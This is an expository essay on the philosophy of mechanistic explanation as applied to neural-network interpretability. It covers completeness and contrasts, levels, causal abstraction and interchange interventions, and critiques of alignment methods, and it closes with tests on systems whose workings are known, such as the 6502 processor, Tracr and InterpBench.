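Craver's 2006 paper describes an ideally complete model as one that includes everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. Critics concluded that mechanists must think more detail is always better. On that view, the best explanation of memory would go down to fundamental physics, and biologists' explanations would be bad because they leave nearly everything out.

Craver denies holding this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he replies that the 2006 paper already accepted that an ideally complete description would be unwieldy, and that scientists have good practical reasons to leave things out. This doesn't fully answer the critics, because if convenience is the only reason to omit a detail, the unwieldy version is still the better explanation.

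Craver and Kaplan gave a stronger answer in 2020. Only relevant details improve an explanation, and what is relevant depends on a contrast. Nobody simply asks why something happened. They ask why it happened and not some particular alternative, even if they leave the alternative unstated. An explanation of why P and not P′ is Salmon-complete if it contains all the factors that are relevant to P rather than P′, and nothing else. (Interpretability researchers also measure the "completeness" of circuits, but they mean other things by it.)

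The earlier one-neuron network, which outputs max(0, a − b) + b, shows how much the choice of contrast matters. The table gives the effect of changing one thing at a time when the inputs are positive.

| Change to the network | Output |
|---|---|
| None | the larger of a and b |
| The neuron no longer subtracts b | a + b |
| The neuron also passes on negative values | a |
| The output no longer includes the neuron | b |
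| The output no longer adds b | a − b if a is larger, otherwise 0 |

The network gives the larger of a and b rather than their sum because the neuron subtracts b. It gives the larger number rather than simply a because the neuron cuts off negative values. Each explanation is complete for its own contrast, even though it leaves out the factor that explains the other. Describing all the wiring in either case would add detail but make the explanation worse.

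Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, points out that accounts of mechanistic explanation required that nothing relevant be missing, but did not specify how anyone could demonstrate this. He proposes using simulation. If a mathematical model of the known parts reproduces the phenomenon, those parts are probably enough to explain it. But as with the curve detectors that researchers rebuilt by hand, a successful simulation would not show that the system really has those parts.

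### Trouble with contrasts

Matej Kohár and Beate Krickel accept the appeal to contrasts but argue that Craver and Kaplan must revise it. Craver has often treated explanations as things in the world, so that the mechanism itself explains the phenomenon. But when a neuron fires, it doesn't contain a further object that is its firing rather than staying silent. Contrasts belong to descriptions, so completeness must belong to descriptions too. And if every contrast had its own mechanism, a single neuron would contain as many mechanisms as there are questions to ask about it.

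They also propose a procedure for finding the relevant factors, which Krickel and colleagues illustrate with a neuron whose action potential always peaks at 30 millivolts and never higher:

1. Find the mechanism that produces the peak of 30 millivolts.
2. Find the mechanisms that produce higher peaks.
3. Among those, pick the one most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between these two that all the other mechanisms with higher peaks share.

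Krickel and colleagues use this procedure to defend explanations that mention very few parts. Their example is a study of Alzheimer's disease in which Yu and colleagues divided the brain into 90 regions and measured how closely the regions' rhythms matched in several frequency bands. The regions best connected in healthy people were the most disrupted in patients, and patients in whom these regions were less connected did worse on cognitive tests. According to Krickel and colleagues, "damage to well-connected regions" is not a filler term, because listing every patient's connections would not help explain why some patients have cognitive deficits and others do not. Their argument is convincing about what form an answer can take, but they acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, so the damage may not be what makes the difference.

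Because of its last step, the procedure gives informative answers only if one first restricts which alternative mechanisms count, for example to those that differ from the actual one by a single change. Judging by the table, the small network gives the larger number rather than simply a because of the neuron's cut-off. But another network could keep the cut-off and still give a if its neuron and its output both ignored b. The networks that output a therefore don't all lack the cut-off. All they must have in common is that b makes no difference to the output, which was nearly given in the question.

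Kohár and Krickel also ask how deep an explanation must go. If a channel is relevant to the pulse, the protein's parts seem relevant to the channel, and their atoms to those parts, so even including "only relevant details" could require describing the lowest level. They answer that an explanation can stop at crucial points of intervention, where one can produce the phenomenon with the least effort. Krickel and colleagues admit that where these points lie may depend on which experimental tools are available. This criterion offers less guidance for trained networks than for cells, since a program can overwrite one number or a whole layer about equally easily.

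### Quarter-neurons

All of this assumes that someone has already divided the system into parts. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have not explained how to make this division. As an example, she compares four models of a neuron that releases neurotransmitter at one end when other neurotransmitter molecules reach the opposite end.

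- The textbook model describes how the molecules bind to receptors, channels open, sodium rushes in, the change in voltage spreads along the cell, and calcium enters at the far end and triggers the release.
- Another model replaces part of this chain with a slight vibration of the membrane, which always accompanies the binding but has no effect on the release.
- Another divides the neuron into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next.
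- The last describes every atom.

All four models contain organized parts that change in regular ways and give the correct output for a given input, but only the textbook model seems to be a good explanation. Franklin-Hall thinks mechanists need three standards to rule out the others: a model must describe causes, divide the system into the right parts, and describe it at the right level. In her view, mechanists have yet to spell out any of these standards.

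Mechanists' account is strongest on causes. Matched experiments would exclude the vibration, because stopping it would not stop the release. But the quarter-neurons would pass the same tests. Silencing the second quarter stops the release, stimulating it produces the release, and recording from it during normal operation shows that it is active. The quarters are parts of the mechanism, but tests for whether a part belongs were not designed to show whether its boundaries are drawn sensibly.

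Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini argued in 2016 that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves out detail, because the phenomenon is usually general and its explanation should pick out what the instances have in common. This is a good reason to reject the atomic model, since no two neurons have their atoms in the same arrangement. It gives no reason to reject the quarter-neurons, because they are already highly abstract.

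James Woodward's idea of proportionality gives a more exact rule for how specific a cause should be. An explanation should convey the conditions under which the outcome would have been different, and only those. *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* (Blanchard 2020) illustrates this with a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and now pecks at a scarlet one. "It pecked because the thing was scarlet" wrongly suggests that the pigeon would not have pecked at crimson. "It pecked because the thing was red" is better because it doesn't suggest this.

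Franklin-Hall objects that this rule goes too far. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles it or offers it food. Then "because the thing was red, or someone tickled the pigeon, or someone offered it food" covers more of the conditions for pecking, so by this rule it should be an even better explanation. Blanchard replies that the purpose of an explanation is to identify changes that would have made a difference, and the long answer does this badly. Someone who hears it doesn't know whether to change the color, stop the tickling or take away the food.

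Blanchard's reply works for the pigeon, but it concerns the causes of single events. Siegel and Craver say it is still open whether ideas like proportionality can settle the right level for explanations in terms of parts. Such ideas do not obviously exclude the quarter-neurons. If each quarter is either active or inactive, and the neuron releases its transmitter only when all four become active in turn, a description in terms of quarters is neither too specific nor too general.

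An explanation in terms of quarter-neurons is weaker because it answers few questions. Craver requires an explanation to cover the conditions that prevent or alter a phenomenon as well as those that trigger it. The poison tetrodotoxin stops action potentials by blocking sodium channels, and removing sodium from the fluid around the cell also stops them. The textbook model accounts for both effects, while the quarter-neuron model shows only that the quarters stop working. This makes the textbook model better, but it doesn't mean the quarter-neuron model explains nothing. Requiring answers to more questions favors finer detail, while proportionality favors less. The balance depends on how broadly one has stated the phenomenon.

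### Craver's levels and Marr's

The word "level" has two meanings in these debates. In Craver's sense, the parts of a mechanism are one level below what they jointly do, and if a part's activity has its own mechanism, that mechanism's parts are one level lower still. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory for events, which researchers divide into encoding, storage and retrieval, each of which they divide further. Such levels are local, so a sodium channel is below the neuron it belongs to but neither above nor below a protein in somebody's liver.

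The vision scientist David Marr used the word "level" for three kinds of question about the same system: what function it computes, what procedure it uses, and what hardware carries out the procedure. The small network computes the larger of two numbers, a and b. It does this by subtracting b from a, replacing a negative result with zero, and adding b back, and a computer chip does the arithmetic. The procedure is not a part of the function in the way that a channel is part of a neuron. All three questions can also be asked about a single attention head, which is itself part of a larger network.

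(A transformer's layers are not levels in either sense. Layer 20 comes after layer 19 but does not consist of it.)

Mixing up the two meanings can make a summary look like an explanation, because an answer to Marr's question about the function may sound like a "high-level explanation" of a network. Siegel and Craver think such answers are useful mainly because they state precisely what needs explaining. On their view, "it gives the larger number" is a phenomenal model. The procedure for finding that number can be part of a mechanistic explanation if its steps correspond to things that happen in the network.

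### Whether a network has one true decomposition

Interpretability researchers often write as if every network had a single correct division into parts. Williams and colleagues point to phrases such as "ground truth" features and "carving" networks at their joints, and argue that this assumption is unexamined. It affects how researchers interpret results from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, and researchers treat these items as features. Changing its settings can change the number of features or split a broad feature into several narrow ones. Many researchers see this as a sign that the method has not yet found the true features.

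Williams and colleagues reply that nobody expects there to be a single correct way to divide up a biological system. A neuron's firing can be both a step in a larger mechanism and a phenomenon with its own mechanism, which involves ion channels. Neither description is more mechanistic or more real. They recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several models for different purposes. On this view, researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in their work.

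This is persuasive about levels. It also makes the quarter-neurons less of a problem, since a pluralist can accept them as a true description that is of little use to most people. But two useful accounts can't always both be true. Suppose two researchers study a one-neuron network that gives the larger of two numbers. One proposes the familiar wiring, in which the neuron computes a − b and the output adds b, and the other proposes the same wiring with a and b swapped. Both accounts are equally detailed and predict every output correctly. With a = 5 and b = 3, however, silencing the neuron would change the output to 3 on the first account and leave it at 5 on the second. At most one account is right about this network, regardless of what each researcher wants to use it for.

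Craver's 2006 paper contains the distinction that pluralists need. People's interests determine which question they ask and how much detail they want, but once the question is fixed, it is an objective fact whether a given factor is relevant to the answer. Williams and colleagues include intervention among their criteria, and intervention should eventually expose a false account. But their emphasis on usefulness in different research contexts makes a contradiction easier to miss, because two researchers with rival accounts might never try the same intervention.

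The same check applies when features split. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for punctuation, and a larger one has separate features for commas, periods and other marks. If the broad feature is active exactly when at least one of the narrow ones is, and changing it has the same effect as changing them together, the two dictionaries describe the same thing in different amounts of detail. But if the broad feature is inactive on many commas, or changing it has effects that the narrow ones cannot account for, their descriptions of the network conflict, even if they are called different levels.

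## Matching a network's states to an algorithm

Two accounts of a network can match on every output but differ on what happens when someone changes a neuron's value. Causal abstraction is therefore defined as the relation in which a simpler algorithm and a network respond alike to corresponding interventions. Researchers have applied the idea to weather patterns and human brains, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

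The definition needs two translations. One, written τ, turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm, meaning a value for each of its variables. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. They fit together in a diagram:

```
intervention i on the network       -- run -->   state of the network
            |                                            |
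            ω                                            τ
            v                                            v
intervention ω(i) on the algorithm  -- run -->   state of the algorithm
```

The diagram "commutes" if, for every intervention that ω covers, going right and then down from the top left corner leads to the same state as going down and then right. The algorithm is then an abstraction of the network. In the simplest version, constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, the groups don't overlap, and τ computes each variable from its group alone. Some neurons may belong to no group, and τ doesn't use them.

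### A network that adds three numbers

Suppose a network gives the sum of three whole numbers a, b and c, and somebody proposes that it adds the first two before it adds the third:

S = a + b

Y = S + c

Another part of the proposal is that a neuron n₁ holds S. Correct sums are no evidence for this, because a network that adds b and c first gives the same sums. The proper test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching used to test whether a network state represents a named variable. The researcher runs the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), but sets n₁ to the value it has on a source input, say (4, 5, 7).

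S is 9 on the source input, so under the algorithm the output should be 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct sum for either input. The network does output 12 if n₁ holds a + b and a second neuron holds c. If n₁ holds only a and the second neuron holds b + c, the swap puts a 4 into n₁ and the output is 4 + 5 = 9.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The score depends heavily on the inputs. In the network where n₁ holds only a, the false proposal still predicts the right output whenever b is the same in both inputs. With random digits from 0 to 9, this happens one time in ten, so the proposal scores 10%. With only zeros and ones, it scores 50%. A middling score therefore means little without knowing what a false proposal would score on the same inputs.

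*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers can realistically aim only for approximate abstraction with large language models. Suppose a network adds correctly except that it answers 20 for (7, 7, 7). An algorithm with that mistake written into it fits the network better than plain addition. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) suggest that plain addition may still be the better explanation, because it is simpler and lets researchers describe the answer 20 as an error.

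Swaps can also refute an algorithm that sounds right. The one-neuron network for the larger of two numbers computes max(0, a − b) and adds b. One might describe it as first deciding which number is larger and then passing that number on. Take (5, 3) as the base and (9, 1) as the source. The first number is larger in both, so on this description the swap should change nothing and the output should stay at 5. But the neuron's value on the source is 8, and the network outputs 8 + 3 = 11. The neuron carries the size of the difference as well as its sign. (Geiger and colleagues give a three-neuron network for the maximum as a case where the decide-and-pass algorithm is an abstraction. The same swap makes that network output 8, so their example seems to be mistaken.)

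Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis by swapping activations in ways that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. The hypothesis specifies which inputs are equivalent at each place in the network, and a program replaces activations with those from randomly chosen equivalent inputs. If n₁ carries only a + b, its value on (1, 2, 3) can be replaced with its value on (0, 3, 8), and the output should still be 6. Activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can come from any input. The more of the network's performance survives, the better supported the hypothesis is. However, the test is easier to pass for hypotheses that claim fewer equivalences, and one that counts no two inputs as equivalent permits no swaps, so it passes whatever the network does.

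### Variables spread over several neurons

Trained networks often don't give a variable a neuron of its own. Suppose the two neurons in the adding network hold

n₁ = (a + b) + 2c

n₂ = (a + b) − 2c

and the output is (3n₁ + n₂)/4, which works out to a + b + c. On (1, 2, 3) the neurons are at 9 and −3, and on (4, 5, 7) they are at 23 and −5. Copying n₁ from the source gives 16.5 and copying n₂ gives 5.5, while the algorithm predicts 12. Yet n₁ + n₂ is always twice a + b, and n₁ − n₂ is always four times c. If the researcher takes the sum from the source (18) and keeps the difference from the base (12), the neurons go to 15 and 3, and the output is 12. On a graph of n₁ against n₂, S lies along a diagonal, and turning the axes by 45 degrees gives it an axis to itself.

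Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many dimensions to assign to each variable. For many pairs of inputs, a program rotates the layer's activations, swaps the chosen dimensions, reverses the rotation and runs the rest of the network. The algorithm provides the target output for each pair. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to bring the network's outputs closer to these targets, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the rotation on new pairs of inputs.

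A common test case is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The network receives two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, researchers could not find these intermediate results in groups of individual neurons in a trained network, but rotating one layer was enough to reveal them.

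Training the translation makes the method powerful but also makes the score harder to interpret, because part of the score may be due to the translation rather than the network.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove how bad this can get. They replace the rotation with an arbitrary reversible map, and make five assumptions:

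- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, for any output one cares to name, some activation would make the network give it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for each variable of the algorithm to have one, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

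Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network, as far as interchange interventions can tell.

The proof relies on there being more real numbers than inputs, even if the list of inputs is endless. The map can therefore rewrite a layer so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole original activation, and any variable can be read off any coordinate. After a swap, one coordinate comes from the source and the rest come from the base, a combination that no ordinary input produces. This combination identifies both inputs, and therefore the output that the algorithm requires. The map translates the combination back into an unused activation from which the network gives exactly that output. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

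In the adding example, for a swap between (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 7), the map would give an activation that produces 12. For an algorithm that adds a and c first, it would give one that produces 13. In both cases, the map does the intermediate addition, and the network only turns an activation into an output.

The assumptions are fairly plausible. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random starting weights, ignoring rounding error. The third can fail when a model cannot produce certain tokens, which seems to be rare in practice. The existence proof does not show that anyone could find such a map, so they also trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps.

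The first experiment used the task with two pairs of objects. With rotations, the intermediate results were easy to find in the first layer of a small network and much harder to find in the third. With the more flexible map, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so they gave no indication of where the network stores the intermediate results. The most complex map scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

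The second task was indirect object identification, in which a language model reads about one named person giving something to another and has to supply the receiver's name. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order in which the names recur. The map reached 100% on untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, even though these models had random weights and could not do the task.

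The theorem doesn't cover this result, since it assumes a network that solves the task. An algorithm that solves a task also can't be an abstraction of a network that fails it. The score can still be perfect because it counts swaps between different inputs, and every such swap lets the map steer the output. If the base and the source were the same, the swap would change nothing and the network would still give its wrong answer. These experiments therefore expose a fault in the measure as well as in the unrestricted definition. Reporting the network's ordinary accuracy beside the swap score, as Sutter and colleagues do, shows the problem for untrained networks, but not for a trained network that gets the answers right by some other method.

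Only one algorithm, which begins by copying the first object, scored near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to their map's limited capacity. This was the only algorithm for which the required interventions could not be learned, although Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the experiments as a whole as a sign of that failure.

### Restricting the map to straight lines

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This is reasonable because a network's layers multiply activations by matrices, so later components can easily use information in linear form. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but small networks sometimes do. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks marked a symbol's position by the magnitude of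 a vector, which they called an "onion" representation. Allowing only linear maps would miss variables like these, while allowing non-linear maps requires another way to avoid the theorem. This is the dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper.

In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned the task, while a complex map scored nearly 100% throughout training. This suggests that the linear map reflects something about the network. But the linear map's score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may also have been doing some of the task.

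A linear map can even make a network appear to take a step that it doesn't take. Suppose n₁ holds a + b, n₂ holds a + b + c, and the output copies n₂. A linear map can treat n₁ as S and n₂ − n₁ as c. Replacing S in a run on (1, 2, 3) with its value from (4, 5, 7) then sets n₁ to 9 and keeps the difference at 3, so n₂ becomes 12. The output is 12, as the algorithm predicts, and the match is perfect for any inputs. But the network computes the total in one step, and silencing n₁ would not change the output. If the two neurons instead held a + b + c and a + b − c, a rotation would be enough to get the same perfect score.

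Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a logic circuit with the same structure. They grant that many people would deny that it implements the algorithm, but are inclined to say it does, because the map gives a user complete control over the output in the algorithm's terms. That verdict seems too generous if the question is how the network gets its answers, because matched experiments on the neurons would show that n₁ makes no difference to the output. An account that treats n₁ as an intermediate step is therefore wrong about this network.

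### The subspace patching illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes a related way a linear method can fail, in which patching acts through a normally inactive pathway.

Imagine a component with two directions, p and q. The value along p is 1 on inputs with some feature and −1 on inputs without it, but no later component uses p. Later components respond to q, but its value is 0 on every normal input. The network handles the feature somewhere else. Patching p has no effect, and neither does patching q, since patching q only replaces one zero with another.

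Suppose a researcher now patches along the diagonal between them. The source is at (1, 0) and the base is at (−1, 0). Moving the base along the diagonal until its position in that direction matches the source's takes it to (0, 1). This sets q to 1, a value it never normally has, and the output changes. The diagonal combines a direction that tracks the feature without affecting anything with a direction that can affect the output but normally doesn't. But because the output changed, the researcher would naturally conclude that the network represents the feature along the diagonal.

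The matching condition on experiments with cells requires induced activity to resemble natural activity. If we measure only along the diagonal, the patch meets this condition because the source has that value, but the complete activation (0, 1) violates it. Makelov and colleagues expect large activation spaces to commonly contain pairs of directions that can produce this illusion, and they show that it extends to subspaces with more dimensions. Distributed alignment search seems particularly vulnerable to it, since the method looks for any subspace that gives the desired outputs.

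Zhengxuan Wu and others replied in 2024. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the original paper and the reply, so the two sides are not far apart. In Sutter and colleagues' summary, the reply argues that the illusions may be artifacts of particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on one's definition of causality. Jørgensen and colleagues later made the point about causality too. That point is fair if one only wants to control the model, since patching the diagonal does control it, but it doesn't show that the model normally works this way. Similarly, a neuron that can make a worm back up, but that taps never excite, plays no part in the worm's response to taps.

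### Simplicity, new inputs and other individuals

Researchers could ask how complex a map has to be before it succeeds, instead of fixing one kind of map. The answer is informative, since early in the training of the largest Pythia model only the more complex maps scored near 100%, while later much simpler ones did too. But nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow. Sutter and colleagues observe that researchers never settled the same argument about probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from activations.

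Testing generalization looks more promising. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the map failed, as expected of something close to a lookup table. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in some way that is irrelevant to the algorithm. An ordinary held-out test is not enough, because their maps did generalize to unseen inputs of the same kind.

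Geiger, Harding and Icard keep a permissive definition of implementation and accept that, without limits on the map, nearly every network implements every suitable algorithm. They treat whether citing the algorithm explains anything as a separate question, and their account of explanation centers on predicting new behavior. People usually want to know what a system will do next, perhaps after more training, rather than to understand a fixed list of responses. If a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by the obvious algorithm, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, and failure would count against the explanation. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how models would do on altered tasks, such as a question about prices with a different currency.

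This is a good test for excluding lookup tables, but it doesn't exclude the adding network with the idle neuron, because the map there works for every triple of numbers. Excluding that case requires an experiment on the neuron itself.

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins look to biological practice for a limit on which maps to allow. They build on the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement in their work on neural networks as models of the brain. No two animals' brains match neuron for neuron, so neuroscientists already need some class of maps to compare individuals. Cao and Yamins propose using the same class to compare a model with a brain. This is attractive because the limit depends on differences between individuals rather than on the researcher's wish for a good fit. Researchers could do something similar for networks by asking which maps connect networks trained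 from different random starts. They would still have to decide first when two individuals work in the same way, which is often in doubt for networks.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks share an algorithm without naming the algorithm. They create variants of one network by altering parts that don't affect the behavior, so the variants should share its algorithm. They then check whether they can distinguish the variants from the other network using linear similarity between activations. They tested this on transformers built to detect whether a list is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and only 0.01 with two counting algorithms. This result is encouraging, but the method assumes that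 linear similarity is the right measure.

### The mechanists' requirements

Causal abstraction formalizes the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, but it does not by itself exclude mere summaries of behavior. Geiger and colleagues treat a purely behavioral test as abstraction by an algorithm with two variables, the input and the output, so a formula that only predicts a network's answers can qualify. An algorithm is informative about the network's inner workings only if it has intermediate variables and the researcher tests them.

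The theory gives a good account of which details are relevant. Geiger and colleagues show that any constructive abstraction consists of ignoring some variables, merging others, and treating some of their values as the same. They connect the last operation with proportionality. A detail can be left out if the algorithm still predicts the result of every permitted intervention without it. For the network that finds the larger of two numbers, the algorithm must keep the size of the difference.

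Interchange interventions also satisfy part of the matching condition, because every value they insert comes from a real run. But an inserted value and the rest of the network's state may still form a combination that never occurs in a real run, as on the diagonal.

The definition doesn't require the groups of neurons to be sensible working parts, so an account in terms of quarter-neurons could pass. It also doesn't place the algorithm and the network on two mechanistic levels. Their relation is closer to the one Marr describes between a procedure and the hardware that runs it.

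The definition also allows several algorithms to fit the same network, even with sensible maps. Sun and Toneva therefore treat a good match as necessary but not sufficient to show that the network implements the algorithm. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, discuss this in terms of identifiability, which means that the evidence and criteria in use single out one explanation. Interventions usually narrow the candidates to a class whose members all predict the same results for the experiments performed. They compare this to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized, that can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. Similarly, a researcher who can't separate two algorithms with one kind of swap may be able to do so with another, such as silencing the neuron that only one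 of them uses.

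## Tests on systems whose workings are known

Because nobody can look up the correct explanation of a trained network, researchers can test an explanation method on a system that somebody designed, or on a network so small that they can list every candidate explanation.

### Three video games on one processor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor used in early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines. Another team had already photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors, so a program could simulate every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording ran the start of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip.

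Electrical engineering students learn that such a processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by sending two stored numbers to an adder. The adder is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead to a description like this.

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording first lesioned the processor by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on. They counted a game as lost if the processor never drew its first frame. Lesioning any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, any one of another 200 stopped two, and any one of another 186 stopped only one. Lesioning any one of the rest, about 45% of the chip's transistors, stopped none.

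Jonas and Kording consider it grossly misleading to call one of the 186 transistors a "Donkey Kong transistor", because transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that any program can use. Suppose a certain transistor, when stuck on, prevents the adder from carrying a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth. The processor still adds 2 and 3 correctly but gets 8 + 8 wrong. If Donkey Kong is the only game that needs this carry before its first frame, it is the only one that fails to start.

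This transistor is part of the mechanism that starts Donkey Kong, but it does the same job in every game. Donkey Kong differs from the other games in its program. An explanation of the transistor would have to include that it helps to carry a digit. A reader who knows only that Donkey Kong needs the transistor cannot tell what it does or which other games would fail without it.

The lesions also had more ordinary weaknesses. A transistor that is stuck on may disturb its neighbors as well as failing to perform its own function. The test ended at the first frame, so a transistor whose lesion had no effect may be needed later in the game. Starting a game is also a poor choice of phenomenon because it involves so many operations. Jonas and Kording note that the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single arithmetic operation.

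In another analysis, Jonas and Kording treated a transistor's switch from off to on as a neuron firing, and compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly "tuned" to brightness, as neurons in the visual system can be. None of the five they show is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspect that the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game, a kind of confound that is a common risk when researchers record activity without intervening on it.

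The analyses of connectivity did slightly better. An algorithm sorted the transistors around three of the chip's registers (small stores for numbers) by their wiring. It found one group that retains the chip's state from step to step and others that mostly invert signals. These groups are real, but they don't explain how the processor computes. Jonas and Kording also tried Granger causality, which infers that one region influences another if the first region's past activity helps predict the second's. It correctly showed the registers affecting the accumulator, where the processor keeps the results of arithmetic. But it wrongly showed two independent parts of the decoder communicating during Donkey Kong, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall.

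Activation patching is a better tool than any of these because a researcher can choose two prompts that differ in one respect, but it can still locate a component without explaining it. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) criticize many interpretability studies for finding a component with a causal effect and never specifying what it does. They cite work on factual recall in GPT models, where finding the layers that carry a fact did not mean that researchers could change the fact by editing those layers.

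### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that translates a written program into a transformer's weights. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations match what transformers can do. The tool turns operations that change the value at each position separately into MLP blocks, and operations that select positions and average their values into attention heads.

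Their main example computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The program has three steps:

1. Mark each position with 1 if its token is "x", and with 0 otherwise.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

On the input "x a c x", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled transformer, an MLP block carries out step 1 and an attention head carries out steps 2 and 3. Of the residual stream's 14 dimensions, 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the answer. Anyone can check an explanation of this network against the program.

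In compiled networks, though, most weights are zero and each variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into shared dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions while keeping each layer's output close to the original. They left all the other weights unchanged. A compressed network for sorting numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, on a scale where 1 is identical. The compiled network had represented each number's target position by activating one of several dimensions, but the compressed one seemed to represent it by the size of a single value. Even this small amount of training had changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described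 it exactly.

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to read compiled weights and write out the program. It reproduced the program exactly in over 30% of tests, and in over 70% it wrote one that computed the same function. They count the latter as valid decompilations. That is too generous for judging explanations, because two programs can compute the same function by different steps. (Some of the differences may be trivial, such as the order of two independent lines.)

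### Training a network to contain a chosen circuit

One can also train a network to use a particular algorithm instead of writing its weights directly. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers this way for *InterpBench*, all but one of them from RASP programs. They assigned each step of the algorithm to particular attention heads or MLP blocks. During training, they swapped these components' activations between inputs and adjusted the weights until the network gave the output that the algorithm required.

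A flaw in an existing version of this training let components without an assigned step also affect the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore swapped those components as well and penalized the network whenever its output changed. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right output every time in validation.

They then ran five methods that search for circuits automatically. One, ACDC, works backward from the output and removes each connection that makes little difference. Edge attribution patching is quicker because it estimates the effects of all connections at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. ACDC was among the best. Plain edge attribution patching did badly, but a version that averages gradients over several points did about as well as ACDC.

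The score in these comparisons is roughly the chance that a method ranks a connection from the planted circuit above one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) extended the collection and trained a neural network on some of its circuits to recognize others. The network's median score on 16 held-out cases was 0.946, and another method they adapted reached 0.950.

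A method can score this high and still make many errors when the circuit is small. Suppose 10 of a network's 1,000 connections belong to the circuit. A method that finds 9 of them and wrongly includes 5% of the rest returns about 50 false connections along with the 9 true ones. The scores also measure only whether a method found the right connections, not what any component computes. InterpBench does not test whether a method has found the right part of an attention head, because Gupta and colleagues trained the networks without constraining how each head does its job.

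The planted circuits may not fully account for the networks' behavior. One of the 16 networks computes the fraction of tokens that are "x". Gupta and colleagues replaced all activations outside its planted circuit with their averages and counted an answer as correct if it was within 0.05 of the right one. Accuracy fell to zero. With a tolerance of 0.25, which is large for a value between 0 and 1, it was still only 84%. For the networks that classify tokens, accuracy in the same test ranged from 63% to 100%.

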